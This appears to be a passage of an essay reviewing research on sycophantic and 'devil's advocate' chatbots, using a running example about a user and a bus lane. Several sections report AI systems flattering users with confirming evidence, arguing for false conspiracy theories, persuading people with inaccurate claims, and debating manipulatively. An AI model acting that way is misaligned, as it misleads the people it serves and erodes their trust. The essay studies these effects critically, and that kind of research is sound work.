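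### Can a chatbot's objection be authentic?

Whether a language model holds views at all is debatable, but a practical test can avoid that question. Suppose someone asks the model what closed the shops, without mentioning Dana's opinion or assigning it a side. If its answers cast doubt on the bus lane explanation, do so equally for users who disagree with Dana, and change in response to good evidence but not insistence, its objection works much like a sincere one. A devil's advocate mode fails this test because it would argue the opposite if Dana changed sides.

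Dana has good reason to treat the two differently. Suppose the model's own assessments of questions like this are right three times out of four. Its disagreement should then divide her odds by three, lowering her confidence from 70% to 44% before she has heard its reasons. A chatbot that objects to everything would have disagreed whether she was right or wrong, so its disagreement alone shouldn't change her confidence.

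Dana would be right to ignore a devil's advocate's opinion, but not its arguments. A council record showing that most of the shops closed before the bus lane opened is equally good evidence whoever mentions it. Nemeth and colleagues' participants seem to have discounted assigned disagreement more than they should have. They knew that one of the devil's advocates believed what she was saying, so the assignment gave them no reason to take her less seriously than the authentic dissenter.

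It isn't clear whether a "devil's advocate" label on a chatbot would lead people to make the same mistake. To find out, researchers could show people the same objection under different labels. They would ask a model to assess many claims without telling it what anyone thinks, choose claims on which it disagrees with the participant, and then instruct it to argue for its own assessment. The objection would be both assigned and, in the practical sense, sincere, so researchers could truthfully tell some people that it was the model's own assessment and others that it was the work of a devil's advocate. A third group would see it without a label, and a fourth would serve as a neutral control.

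If the same objection moved people eight points when labeled as the model's own assessment but only three when labeled as a devil's advocate's, the label would be responsible for the difference. To test the content, the researchers would keep the label the same and change the text. Some people would read an objection the model wrote while giving its own assessment, and others would read one it wrote when told only to oppose them.

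Participants would rate their agreement and certainty before and after, list their thoughts as they did in Nemeth's first experiment, and then see new evidence. Some of the claims should have known answers, and participants should start out right about some of those. Otherwise, a label that led people to abandon true beliefs could look like a success. The first version should use a single fixed message, because live conversations soon diverge. The researchers could then repeat the experiment in live chats, giving the model the same instructions each time and changing only the label participants see.

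## The view that balanced evidence matters more than opposition

A devil's advocate mode could mislead people even if they took every objection seriously. On the fourth view, a chatbot that gives Dana evidence against whatever she thinks has the same flaw as one that gives her evidence for it, because in both cases her opinion determines which facts she hears. A chatbot designed to inform her would give her the same facts about the closures as it gave a neighbour who loves the bus lane.

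### How evidence chosen to fit a belief misleads

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths put part of this argument into mathematical form in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their imaginary user is like the one in Chandra and colleagues' model. She names an explanation with a probability equal to her belief in it, then updates her belief as though the chatbot's reply were a fair sample of the evidence. Unlike the chatbot in that model, theirs always produces the sort of evidence she would expect if the explanation she named were true.

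Suppose Dana is 70% sure that the bus lane closed the shops, and a fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the true explanation. She names the bus lane 70% of the time, so the chance that the chatbot's next fact points to it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Such a fact would raise her belief to 78%, and a fact pointing the other way would lower it to 61%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average exactly 70%.

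The same thing happens with any number of explanations. If h is an explanation and d a piece of evidence, then:

average belief in h afterwards = Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

The sum is over every d the chatbot might produce. The first p(d) is the probability that the chatbot produces d. The second comes from Bayes' rule and is the probability the user assigned to seeing d. The two are equal because the chatbot bases its evidence on the user's beliefs, so they cancel. The actual reason the shops closed doesn't appear in the calculation.

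Batista and Griffiths then turn from the average user to an individual one and argue that she will grow more and more certain of the explanation she named. This argument assumes that the chatbot keeps producing evidence for her first explanation, whereas the argument about averages assumes that the user names a new one each round.

The step is sound, though for a reason the paper doesn't give. If Dana chooses an explanation afresh each round, with probabilities that match her current beliefs, every sequence of facts is exactly as likely as if she chose one at the start and kept it. For example, the chance that her first two facts both point to the bus lane is 30% either way. She therefore ends up almost certain of some explanation in both versions, although if she chooses afresh each round, it may differ from the one she named first.

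Of 100 people who start where Dana does, about 70 would become convinced that the bus lane closed the shops and about 30 that it didn't, regardless of which was true. Their average belief would still be 70%, so He and colleagues' test, which checks whether starting beliefs predict later changes, would detect no entrenchment. It might detect entrenchment in real people, who probably name the explanation they favour every time. If Dana did that, her average belief would rise from 70% to 71% in the first round.

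### Random examples and a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence.

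If someone guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12, while a disconfirming one might show 2, 8, 14. A third took its sequences from a list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. A fourth had instructions to be enthusiastic and agreeable, and the fifth was the default chatbot. Neither had instructions about which sequences to show.

With random sequences, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 14.1% with the disconfirming chatbot, 11.8% with the agreeable one, 8.4% with the confirming one and 5.9% with the default. The five groups differed significantly overall, and random sequences did significantly better than the default in an unplanned comparison. The disconfirming chatbot did significantly better than the default only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The confirming chatbot did not differ significantly from either of them.

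Batista and Griffiths report no test of the difference between random and disconfirming sequences, the comparison most relevant to a devil's advocate mode. With roughly 100 people in each group, though, a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random sequences. The last figure is less certain because 16.1% of people in the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. But dropout can't explain the difference in how many people found the rule. Even if 16% of the random group had left before their final guess and would all have failed, about 25% would still have found the rule.

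Random examples may have worked better because a disconfirming chatbot only has to contradict the user's latest guess. The sequence 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but still goes up by equal steps, so the user can switch to a similar wrong guess. A random sequence such as 40, 6, 12 rules out several wrong ideas at once, including some the user hasn't stated. For Dana, the nearest equivalent would be a complete list of the closures with their dates, rather than a few shops chosen to contradict her.

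The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so it may reveal little about political convictions. The chatbot could also draw its examples from a known rule, which it wouldn't have when discussing a high street. Still, the default chatbot's poor result suggests that a chatbot can choose one-sided examples without being told to agree. The wording of the question may contribute. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) found that language models' accuracy varied strongly with the slant of the question, so Dana may get a better answer by asking what closed the shops than by asking how the bus lane closed them.

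### What always opposing would do

Extending the earlier calculation, which uses Chandra and colleagues' settings but isn't their own, suggests that a user talking to an opposing chatbot would rarely become nearly certain of the truth. The chatbot draws two true facts and, if it can, reports one that goes against what the user has just said. If p is the probability she gives to the truth, the chance that the next fact supports the truth is 0.84 − 0.48p. This drops below one half once p passes about 0.71, so her belief stalls near that level however long they talk. In a very long conversation, she would be at least 99% sure of the truth less than 1% of the time and would think the falsehood more likely about 11% of the time. With an impartial chatbot, about 82% of users would be at least 99% sure of the truth after 100 rounds.

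But the user stalls only because she mistakes the opposing chatbot for an impartial one. Suppose Dana knows how it works. She says she is 70% sure about the bus lane, and the chatbot objects. Because she expected an objection, her confidence should fall only to 64%. If the chatbot admits that both its facts support her, her confidence should rise to 84%. In this model, a user who knows the chatbot's method learns faster than she would from an impartial chatbot, because she can infer something about both facts from the one it chooses to present.

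That is a point in favour of a clearly labelled devil's advocate mode, but the mode works only if the chatbot sometimes concedes instead of objecting to everything.

### When being less sure is an improvement

An opposing chatbot that makes people less confident has helped them only if they were too confident before. The Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities, shows when lower confidence is an improvement. The score for each belief is the squared difference between the person's confidence and the outcome (1 if the belief is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better.

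Suppose a chatbot cuts people's confidence from 90% to 70% on a large set of beliefs. If q is the share of those beliefs that are true, the average scores are:

- at 90% confidence: 0.01q + 0.81(1 − q)
- at 70% confidence: 0.09q + 0.49(1 − q)

The second is lower only when q is below 0.8.

| Share of beliefs that are true | Score at 90% confidence | Score at 70% confidence | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
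| 60% | 0.33 | 0.25 | Better |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.17 | None |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 | Worse |

If Dana is 90% sure of things that turn out to be true 95% of the time, the cut more than doubles her score.

### Why evidence changes minds about conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they had endorsed, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs served needs other than accuracy and that briefly presenting counterevidence couldn't change them.

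In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why the conversations worked, removing possible causes one at a time. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the AI. The average starting rating was about 81.

| What people received | Average fall in belief |
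|---|---|
| *First experiment (GPT-4)* | |
| Full conversation | 10.9 |
| Same, but the AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Same, with replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Same, presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Same, with a warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Disagreement without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment (GPT-5.2)* | |
| Full conversation | 14.6 |
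| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the full conversation. That chatbot still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. Disagreement without reasons therefore had, at most, about a third of the full conversation's effect.

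People who knew from the warning or the debate format that the AI wanted to change their minds did not clearly resist it, which is relevant to the sceptics' worry about assigned opponents. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so it might have missed modest resistance. People who had often heard arguments against their theory also changed their minds about as much as those who hadn't. A chatbot may therefore have more to add on familiar subjects than the argument-pool explanation suggests, because it can answer the particular evidence someone finds convincing.

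These results support the view that evidence matters, but not necessarily that it needs to be balanced. The chatbot in *Just the Facts* argued against participants' theories, and presumably did little harm because most of those theories were false.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory instead of against it. In four experiments, 3,996 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Fact-checking rated 91% of these theories as false. With OpenAI's standard GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered it by 12.9. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, so the truth had no clear advantage.

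When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. Some of the harm remained because a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, as one did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. A further conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Rathje and colleagues also compared the effects of facts and validation, but on political attitudes instead of conspiracy theories.

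People may correct a false belief when a chatbot gives them good evidence, but not learn how to judge the next claim themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake. Their accuracy improved by an average of 21% while they had a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small and compared people with their own earlier scores, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the decline.

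### Giving each side its own advocate

If two chatbots argue opposite sides, users can hear both whatever their own opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical views. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, and the participant could question either. In another 448, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

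Debate raised the share of correct answers from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, the share fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was large among people with mainstream views but not significant among sceptics. Debate also led to a better Brier score, 0.231 compared with 0.335 (lower is better). Neither score is impressive, since answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

The results for the single adviser show what an opposing chatbot does when it is right and when it is wrong.

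| What the single adviser did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Supported a correct answer | 100% | 89.6% |
| Supported a mistaken answer | 0% | 18.9% |
| Opposed a mistaken answer | 0% | 74.7% |
| Opposed a correct answer | 100% | 49.3% |

Opposition changed about three-quarters of mistaken answers but also about half of correct ones. Since more people were right than wrong at first, accuracy in the sessions with an opposing adviser fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. At these rates, a chatbot that always opposed people would improve their accuracy only if they were initially wrong more than about 40% of the time.

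Debate seems to protect correct answers because each false argument gets a reply. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. However, Rahman and colleagues didn't test an ordinary chatbot, so their results can't show whether debate would work better than the chatbots people already use.

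*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used debates among several AI personas to try to reduce confirmation bias on controversial issues. Such a debate could give Dana a shopkeeper, a bus passenger, a landlord and a council accountant, who would probably raise more possible causes than one speaker for the bus lane and one against it. But there is little evidence about how people respond to these designs. Ghosh and colleagues, who recommend them, note that most work in this area relies on automated measures or expert ratings rather than real users' experience. They also cite research in which language models drifted noticeably from their assigned personas within about eight turns, so a sceptical persona might become agreeable just as Dana starts to rely on it.

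Adding more participants to a discussion doesn't necessarily remove a model's bias either. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tested debates among language models acting as judges, with no people involved. It reports that debate significantly amplified the models' biases in the first round, and that later rounds did little to undo this.

People who watch a debate have biases too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue about who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. Both sides drew on the same story, but in most debates one side argued manipulatively, using extra length, specialist jargon, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on an early piece of information. Among 369 people, this shifted verdicts towards the manipulative side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

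No technique had a significant effect by itself, and the researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one language model, so ordinary debates may be less vulnerable. Still, the result suggests that equal turns aren't enough for balance. If the chatbot defends the bus lane in two plain sentences and attacks it with a page of planning terminology, Dana hasn't heard both sides on equal terms.

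### False balance

The usual objection to two-sided answers is that they mislead people when the evidence is one-sided. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes false balance as presenting an established scientific finding and a fringe view that rejects it as similarly credible.

The objection is right about chatbots that always give each side equal space. Suppose council records show that 16 of the 20 closures came before the bus lane opened. If a chatbot gives Dana four closures from before the opening and four from after, they cancel out, and she stays at 70%. The chatbot has in effect chosen evidence by side, which is the fault that balanced evidence was meant to avoid. An impartial chatbot would report all 20 closures, or a random sample of them, and she would see that most of the evidence counts against her belief.

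Defenders of two-sided formats can point out that people in Rahman and colleagues' study became more accurate after a debate, even though one side argued for the false claim. But people did better with a single adviser that argued for the correct answer. About 84% of their final answers were then right, compared with 70% after a debate. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only about 37% were right. By a rough calculation from these rates, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would do better than a debate.

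The better format depends on how reliable the chatbot is on the question. On a well-established point about vaccines, it should probably state the consensus and explain the evidence, including why some people doubt it. On a local high street that nobody has studied, its own verdict is less reliable, and Dana would gain more from hearing the competing explanations.

User pressure may cause less false balance than people fear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested three open models with prompts that expressed scepticism about the science of climate change, vaccines and evolution, and the models did not shift to false balance. A standing instruction to present both sides could still produce it, because the cause would then be the instruction rather than pressure from the user.

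### When the opponent is too persuasive

An opposing chatbot becomes more dangerous as it gets better at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers, in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the political experiments, each persuader argued for an assigned position on British policy. Among people who initially opposed that position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

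Policy questions don't have correct answers, so the people who changed their minds weren't necessarily wrong to do so. But they could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A chatbot told to oppose a true belief could therefore overturn it with evidence that only sounds good, as GPT-4o did in about half of Rahman and colleagues' cases.

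The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the speed and message length of the elite debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Shorter replies did not have this effect in *Just the Facts*, but they contained only about a third fewer claims. A limit on length might therefore make an opposing chatbot less overwhelming, though it would weaken good arguments along with bad ones.

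Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had also fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. That reduces the danger from a single conversation, but a devil's advocate mode could challenge the same belief every week.

Telling the chatbot to argue truthfully is a more selective safeguard than limiting the length of its arguments. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' study, the instruction weakened the case for conspiracy theories without significantly weakening the case against them. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory truthfully, it failed to promote it, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts. A devil's advocate mode with the same instruction would sometimes have to tell Dana that it couldn't find a good case against her. In the earlier calculation,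 that admission raised her confidence from 70% to 84%.

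## What happens when a chatbot disagrees

An opposing chatbot could help Dana in two ways. It could make her less sure about the bus lane, or it could leave her just as sure as before, when an agreeing chatbot would have made her more sure. If it only does the second, a balanced chatbot could probably do the same, and she wouldn't have to argue. In several experiments, researchers have tested chatbots that disagree with people, and the results are mixed.

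### Lower extremity, or just no rise?

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people in all. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. One group talked to an agreeing chatbot, one to an opposing chatbot and one to the default chatbot, while a control group chatted about dogs and cats. The opposing chatbot was fairly gentle. According to Hedrih, its instructions were to question people's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.

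Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that extremity rose by 2.68 points with the agreeing chatbot. With the opposing chatbot, it ended 2.28 points lower than in the control group. If the first figure is also relative to the control group, the two chatbots left people about five points apart, and opposition produced nearly half of that gap. These changes are small, since on a scale from 0 to 100, someone who started at 70 would end near 73 after agreement and near 68 after opposition.

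The default chatbot didn't significantly increase how extreme people's views were, although the researchers had expected it to. The opposing chatbot made people slightly more moderate than they would have been after talking about pets, rather than undoing any measurable harm from the default one.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and moved on to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 people and added Claude and Gemini. According to the paper's abstract, which summarizes all three experiments, opposing chatbots decreased both extremity and certainty, but it doesn't say compared with what. Some press accounts say people who talked with opposing chatbots did not differ from the control group.

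Iyer's figure for extremity is a comparison with the control group, so it is enough to answer the question for at least one experiment, apparently the one on gun control. The answer for certainty is less clear. Iyer reports that the agreeing chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 points but gives no matching figure for the opposing one. The fall in certainty described in the abstract could be relative to the control group, or only to people whose chatbot agreed with them.

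An effect this small would probably produce conflicting results anyway. If opposition lowers extremity by 2.28 points and individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, which is only a guess, an experiment with 270 people per group, about the size of the first one, would find a statistically significant fall about 60% of the time. Three experiments of that size would all find it only about one time in five.

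### Facts or pushback

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues dropped the default chatbot and used two versions each of the agreeing and opposing chatbots. One version of each supplied facts, while the other only validated what people said or only disagreed with it.

Rathje and colleagues found that when both chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the opposing one, but they found no difference when neither did. They conclude that one-sided facts drive the effect on extremity and certainty. Validation seems to affect mainly how much people enjoy the conversation.

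A chatbot that disagrees without offering facts might tell Dana that it sees things differently and that she may be too quick to blame the council. One that offers facts might tell her that a neighbouring street without a bus lane lost just as many shops. Only the second reply tells her something she didn't know, which should shift her view if the argument-pool explanation is right. That prediction also fits the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, where disagreement shifted beliefs much less when it came without evidence.

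Iyer describes this result as a comparison between agreeing and opposing chatbots, so we can't tell from it which of them moved people. A five-point gap could mean that the agreeing chatbot moved people up five points, that the opposing one moved them down five, or that both contributed.

If facts cause the moderation, defenders of balanced evidence have reason to distrust it. A supporter of gun control who moves from 80 to 76 may have heard only the case against gun control, and these defenders would expect her to move back as soon as she talked to a chatbot with the opposite instructions.

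The result is harder for sceptics about assigned disagreement to explain. People rated the opposing chatbots as highly biased and the agreeing ones as unbiased, yet their views still became less extreme, which should not have happened if they had dismissed everything a biased source told them. But they seem to have inferred the bias from how the chatbot behaved. Nobody had labelled it a "devil's advocate", so the effect of the label itself is still untested.

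The version without facts probably shouldn't count against the second view, that people should look for objections themselves, because telling Dana that she may be wrong is different from asking her what else could have closed the shops.

### Changing sides and staying sure

Song and colleagues found an apparently much larger effect in a much smaller study. They had 83 students each talk with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 for five to ten rounds about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The opposing version said it disagreed and gave a reason, the agreeing version said it completely agreed and gave a reason, and the balanced version gave one argument on each side.

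The researchers classified the answers people gave before and after the chat as support, opposition or no clear stance. Of those who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed category, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one.

The paper reports in its summary table that the opposing chatbot changed significantly more opinions than either the agreeing or the balanced one, but reports in its text that the difference from the agreeing chatbot was not significant. The counts support the text. Sixteen of 27 people changed their opinions with the opposing chatbot and nine of 27 with the agreeing one, which gives p = 0.056 on the test that Song and colleagues used. The difference from the balanced chatbot is significant on that test (p = 0.034), but a standard correction for small samples would raise the p-value to 0.064.

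It is also odd that a third of the students changed position after a chatbot had agreed with everything they said. Perhaps many of them had no settled view about economic growth and would have answered differently a few minutes later anyway, but without a neutral control, there is no way to know how many. The students were also sharing their screens with a member of the research team during the chat, which may have made some of them more willing to concede.

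That same team member then posed as a discussion partner, disagreed with each student using a fixed set of arguments, and gradually moved towards a consensus. Students who had talked with the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of these rounds, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. So the students who had changed their minds most often with a chatbot were not the ones who agreed most often with a person. They may have picked up a habit of arguing, or students who had talked with the agreeing chatbot may have become used to agreeing.

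Like the people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, these students trusted the opposing chatbot less. But they often said it reasoned well, and some said this was why they reconsidered. Dana could distrust a chatbot's motives and still notice that it made a good point about the rents.

Song and colleagues recorded which side people were on but not how sure they were. Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in a study of 482 people, using personal dilemmas instead of policy issues. Confidence rose after the chatbot agreed with people and did not fall significantly after it disagreed.

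At face value, disagreement prevented a rise in confidence but didn't lower it below where it started, which is the weaker of the two benefits. But a fall that isn't significant may still be real, and 482 people is a small sample for detecting an effect of the size that Rathje and colleagues found.

The other experiments on personal problems don't settle the question. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral control. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in users' certainty between agreeing and balanced chatbots, though we would expect one if agreement reliably made people surer.

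### Warmer feelings, same opinions

In most political arguments, people can guess what the other person thinks from that person's party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to separate party from opinion. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue that mattered to them and write down their position. A language model summarised each position, and participants could correct the summary. Participants then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a member of either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them.

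A Democrat who opposed tariffs might therefore meet a Republican who also opposed them, or a fellow Democrat who favoured them. Kim and colleagues used the agreeing member of the person's own party as their baseline because people have that kind of political conversation most often. This is a sensible baseline for everyday life, but an agreeing chatbot is not a neutral control.

Affective polarisation averaged 47.5 points out of 100 before the conversations. Afterwards, it was lower in all three other groups than in the baseline group.

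| Who the chatbot claimed to be | Affective polarisation compared with the baseline | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreeing | 3.12 points lower | Colder feelings towards own party |
| Other party, agreeing | 5.29 points lower | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
| Other party, disagreeing | 3.02 points lower | Warmer feelings towards the other party |

The largest improvement came when a chatbot aligned with the opposing party agreed with the user. Disagreement from a chatbot aligned with the user's own party narrowed the gap in feelings toward the two parties, but mostly by making people like their own side less, which not everyone would consider an improvement. The effect of disagreement from an opposing-party chatbot disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suspect this effect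 came from an instruction to stay civil.

People also came to see the parties as closer together. Compared with the baseline group, those who met an opponent who agreed with them estimated the distance between the two parties on their issue to be 9.64 points smaller, and those who met a dissenter from their own party estimated it to be 4.62 points smaller.

People's own positions did not change. Neither kind of disagreement made them more moderate than the agreeing chatbot did, and neither hardened their views. A devil's advocate mode built on this pattern might make Dana think better of people who support the bus lane while leaving her just as convinced that the lane closed the shops.

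At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again in what looked like an unrelated survey. The groups no longer differed in warmth or in how far apart they thought the parties were. The only remaining effect was that people who had met a dissenter from their own party saw a larger distance between their own position and their party's than the baseline group did. The difference was 3.89 points, down from 5.36 straight after the conversation.

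The effects also varied by party. Among Democrats, both a dissenting Democrat and an agreeing Republican reduced polarisation, but among Republicans, only an agreeing Democrat had a significant effect. These comparisons were exploratory, so the results are tentative and need further testing.

### Why the results differ

The four studies asked different things of their opposing chatbots.

| Study | Topic and length | What it measured | Result for the opposing chatbot |
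|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, gun control | Gun control, a brief chat | Extremity | 2.28 points lower than a neutral control |
| Atamer and colleagues | Personal dilemmas | Confidence | No significant fall, but a rise after agreement |
| Song and colleagues | Growth and the environment, five to ten rounds | Change of stated position | 59%, against 31% with a balanced chatbot and 33% with an agreeing one |
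| Kim and colleagues | An issue each person chose, up to four exchanges | Movement in own position | No difference from an agreeing chatbot of the person's own party |

The sharpest conflict is between Rathje and colleagues, who found that agreeing and opposing chatbots left people about five points apart, and Kim and colleagues, who found no such gap. A small sample can't easily explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues had about 500 people in each group, and their estimates for other questions on the same 100-point scale had margins of error of roughly one to two and a half points, so they would probably have detected a five-point difference.

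How each study scores a change of mind matters, though. Suppose a chatbot moves three people towards the other side, and any answer above 50 counts as support.

| Answer before and after | Change in extremity | Movement towards the other side | Changed position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 60 | Falls by 30 | 30 points | No |
| 60 to 30 | Rises by 10 | 30 points | Yes |
| 55 to 45 | None | 10 points | Yes |

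Song and colleagues used a measure similar to the one in the last column. It leaves out the person who moved from 90 to 60 but includes the one who barely moved, so small shifts can produce a high percentage on a topic where many people start near the middle. That may be most of the reason 59% looks so much bigger than 2.28 points.

The same table makes the other conflict harder to explain. Average extremity understates how far people moved when some of them cross the midpoint. Kim and colleagues scored movement towards or away from the side where each person started, as in the third column, which captures the movement of all three people. This method should have been better at detecting persuasion, but they still found none.

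The statements people rated may explain more. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rated a summary of their own words that they had approved a few minutes earlier, so most presumably began close to full agreement. Lowering the rating meant taking back something they had said, whereas someone can soften a little on gun control without retracting any particular statement.

These participants had also chosen an issue they cared about. If the argument-pool explanation is right, people should change their views less when they already know the arguments, and Song and colleagues' students had probably thought less about economic growth and pollution than these participants had about their chosen issue. But topic alone can't explain the difference from Rathje and colleagues' results, because few subjects are more familiar to Americans than gun control.

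The party labels may have drawn attention away from the arguments. When a chatbot announces that it is a Republican, a Democrat learns something about Republicans, and the opinions that changed were about the parties. An objection from the other party is also easy to predict and discount. Yet people didn't change their minds when the objection came from their own side either, so partisan hostility can't fully explain the result. For the labels to explain this, any label, friendly or hostile, would have to make people attend to who is speaking. Kim and colleagues couldn't test that because all their chatbots had a party.

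Factual content is the only one of these explanations that anyone has tested by random assignment. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, the gap between agreement and opposition appeared only when the chatbots supplied facts. A chatbot playing an ordinary party member for four exchanges may offer more opinion than fact. If so, it should behave like the chatbots in that experiment that didn't supply facts. Counting the factual claims in Kim and colleagues' transcripts would be an easy way to check.

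Facts can't explain everything, however, because agreement still raised confidence in Atamer and colleagues' study when the topic was a personal dilemma, where the chatbot knows little beyond what the user has told it. Someone who asks whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding wants a judgement more than information, so a bare "yes" may be enough to reassure her. A bare "no" is easier to dismiss, because she knows her sister and the chatbot doesn't. This would explain the lopsided result that Atamer and colleagues found, but it is a guess.

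In Sharma and colleagues' early experiment, the opposing chatbot's facts also had little effect. But the balanced chatbot they compared it with gave people opposing facts too, so an effect would have been much harder to detect than in a comparison with a chat about pets.

### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers need to test an opposing chatbot and a neutral control in the same experiment, on more than one kind of topic, to find out whether opposition lowers extremity and certainty or only fails to raise them. They could randomly assign people to six groups: a neutral control, a default chatbot, a balanced one, an agreeing one, an opposing one that supplies facts, and an opposing one that only disagrees. The agreeing and balanced chatbots should supply facts too, so that people in those groups don't learn less than people given facts by the opposing chatbot.

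Each group would have three versions, one for policy questions, one for personal dilemmas and one for factual claims with known answers. About half the participants should begin with the correct answer on the factual claims, for the same reason as in the proposed test of labels.

The experiment would have to be large. If individual changes again have a standard deviation of 12 points, researchers need about 760 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Eighteen groups of that size come to about 13,700 people. Hackenburg and colleagues worked at a similar scale, collecting nearly 19,000 conversations for their work on persuasion. If the opposing chatbot had no effect, a study of this size would still be informative, because the margin of error on a typical estimate would be about 1.2 points, small enough to rule out a fall like the one on gun control.

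Participants should rate both a statement written by the researchers and a summary of their own view. If opposition changes the first rating but not the second, people's reluctance to disown their own words probably explains Kim and colleagues' null result. The researchers should report certainty separately and show how many people crossed the midpoint. Finally, they should give everyone new evidence to see whether opposition made beliefs easier to revise.

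Researchers also need to check that the chatbots followed their instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, measured how often sycophantic behaviours appeared in the replies and asked participants how they perceived the chatbot. The main analysis should still include all participants, whatever they noticed. In Kim and colleagues' study, only 1,456 of 1,983 participants passed the check on what the chatbot was supposed to be. The effects were somewhat larger among them, but those who pass may differ from those who fail, and excluding those who fail means the groups are no longer strictly random.

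The first experiment could leave party labels and the manner of disagreeing to a second. To test party labels, the second could present the same opposing arguments from a chatbot that claims to be a Democrat, one that claims to be a Republican and one that claims no party. Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel have already varied the manner of disagreeing in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. According to *Designed to Agree*, the chatbot in those experiments challenged people's political views in three different ways.

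A devil's advocate mode would be worth adding if the opposing chatbot with facts left people less certain than the neutral control did, mainly about claims they had got wrong. If it reduced certainty more than the agreeing chatbot but no more than the balanced and default ones, a developer could get the same benefit by making the ordinary chatbot less sycophantic. If disagreeing without facts had no effect on any topic, Dana's chatbot would have no reason to object until it had found something to tell her about the shops.

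## Whether people choose disagreement and whether its effects last

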